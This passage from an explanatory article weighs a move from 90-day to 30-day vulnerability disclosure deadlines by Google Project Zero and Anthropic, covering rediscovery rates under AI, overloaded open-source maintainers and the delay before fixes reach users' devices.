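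The deadline would have to work 99.7% of the time at RAND's rate of 0.0001 a day, 93% of the time at the Harvard rate for Android, and only 55% of the time at the hypothetical rate of 0.02 a day. So a 30-day deadline is easy to defend if AI has increased rediscovery tenfold, but hard to defend if the 2017 rates still hold. The calculation leaves out some benefits of publishing. Users who know about an unfixed flaw can switch off the affected feature, and vendors who see a deadline enforced may fix the next flaw sooner.

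AI weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers. Project Zero reasoned that its reports usually described only one part of a full attack, so turning one into a working attack took a lot of skill and work, and anyone who could do that could also find other flaws. If attackers can now exploit a flaw almost immediately after seeing its patch, as Silvanovich assumes, a detailed report should be at least as useful to them. The number of unfixed flaws may not stay small either.

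#### Too many reports

Open-source maintainers also object that a deadline doesn't give them more time. Jeremy Stanley, whom Walton (2026) quotes in a mailing-list reply, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Even with a 90-day window, maintainers have fixed only a small share of what Anthropic has reported to them.

Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It will keep sending patches where it can and agreeing on a pace with projects that have many flaws. Maintainers can also apply for free scans and six months of free access to Claude.

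A ready-made patch saves the work of writing one, but someone who knows the project still has to review it. Free scans could make the review queue longer. Valsorda doubts that outsiders can help much with sorting real flaws from false ones unless the maintainers already trust them. Agreeing on a pace for reports controls how much work arrives, but some confirmed flaws will then wait unreported at Anthropic, and their disclosure deadlines won't start while they wait.

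Open-source projects can respond quickly when the reports are few and of good quality. On Project Zero's list, the maintainers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, closed each of four reports within four days, and Linux kernel developers closed five in 7 to 31 days. Samsung took 36 to 94 days, and the chip designer Imagination took 84 to 101. Large companies may therefore find a 30-day limit harder to meet than small projects that receive a manageable number of reports.

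#### Users who can't patch in time

A quick fix at the source protects users only once it reaches their devices, and the list doesn't record when the FreeType or Linux fixes did. Under Full 30, a phone maker would have about four weeks to ship a FreeType fix that was ready on the second day. It would have no time to ship a Linux fix that took 31 days, because the details would already be public.

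Silvanovich replies that vendors should plan for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw anyway, since defenders may not be the first to find it. She encourages ways of protecting users without a finished patch, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable code. Disabling code works for a feature that people can do without for a week. It is less useful for a hospital or power company whose equipment depends on that feature, and Anthropic's offer to agree on a different timetable suits these organizations better.

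Google will have used a 60-day limit for 11 months before it moves to 30, and can check its own list to see whether vendors are keeping up. Anthropic will go straight from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws on 1 January.
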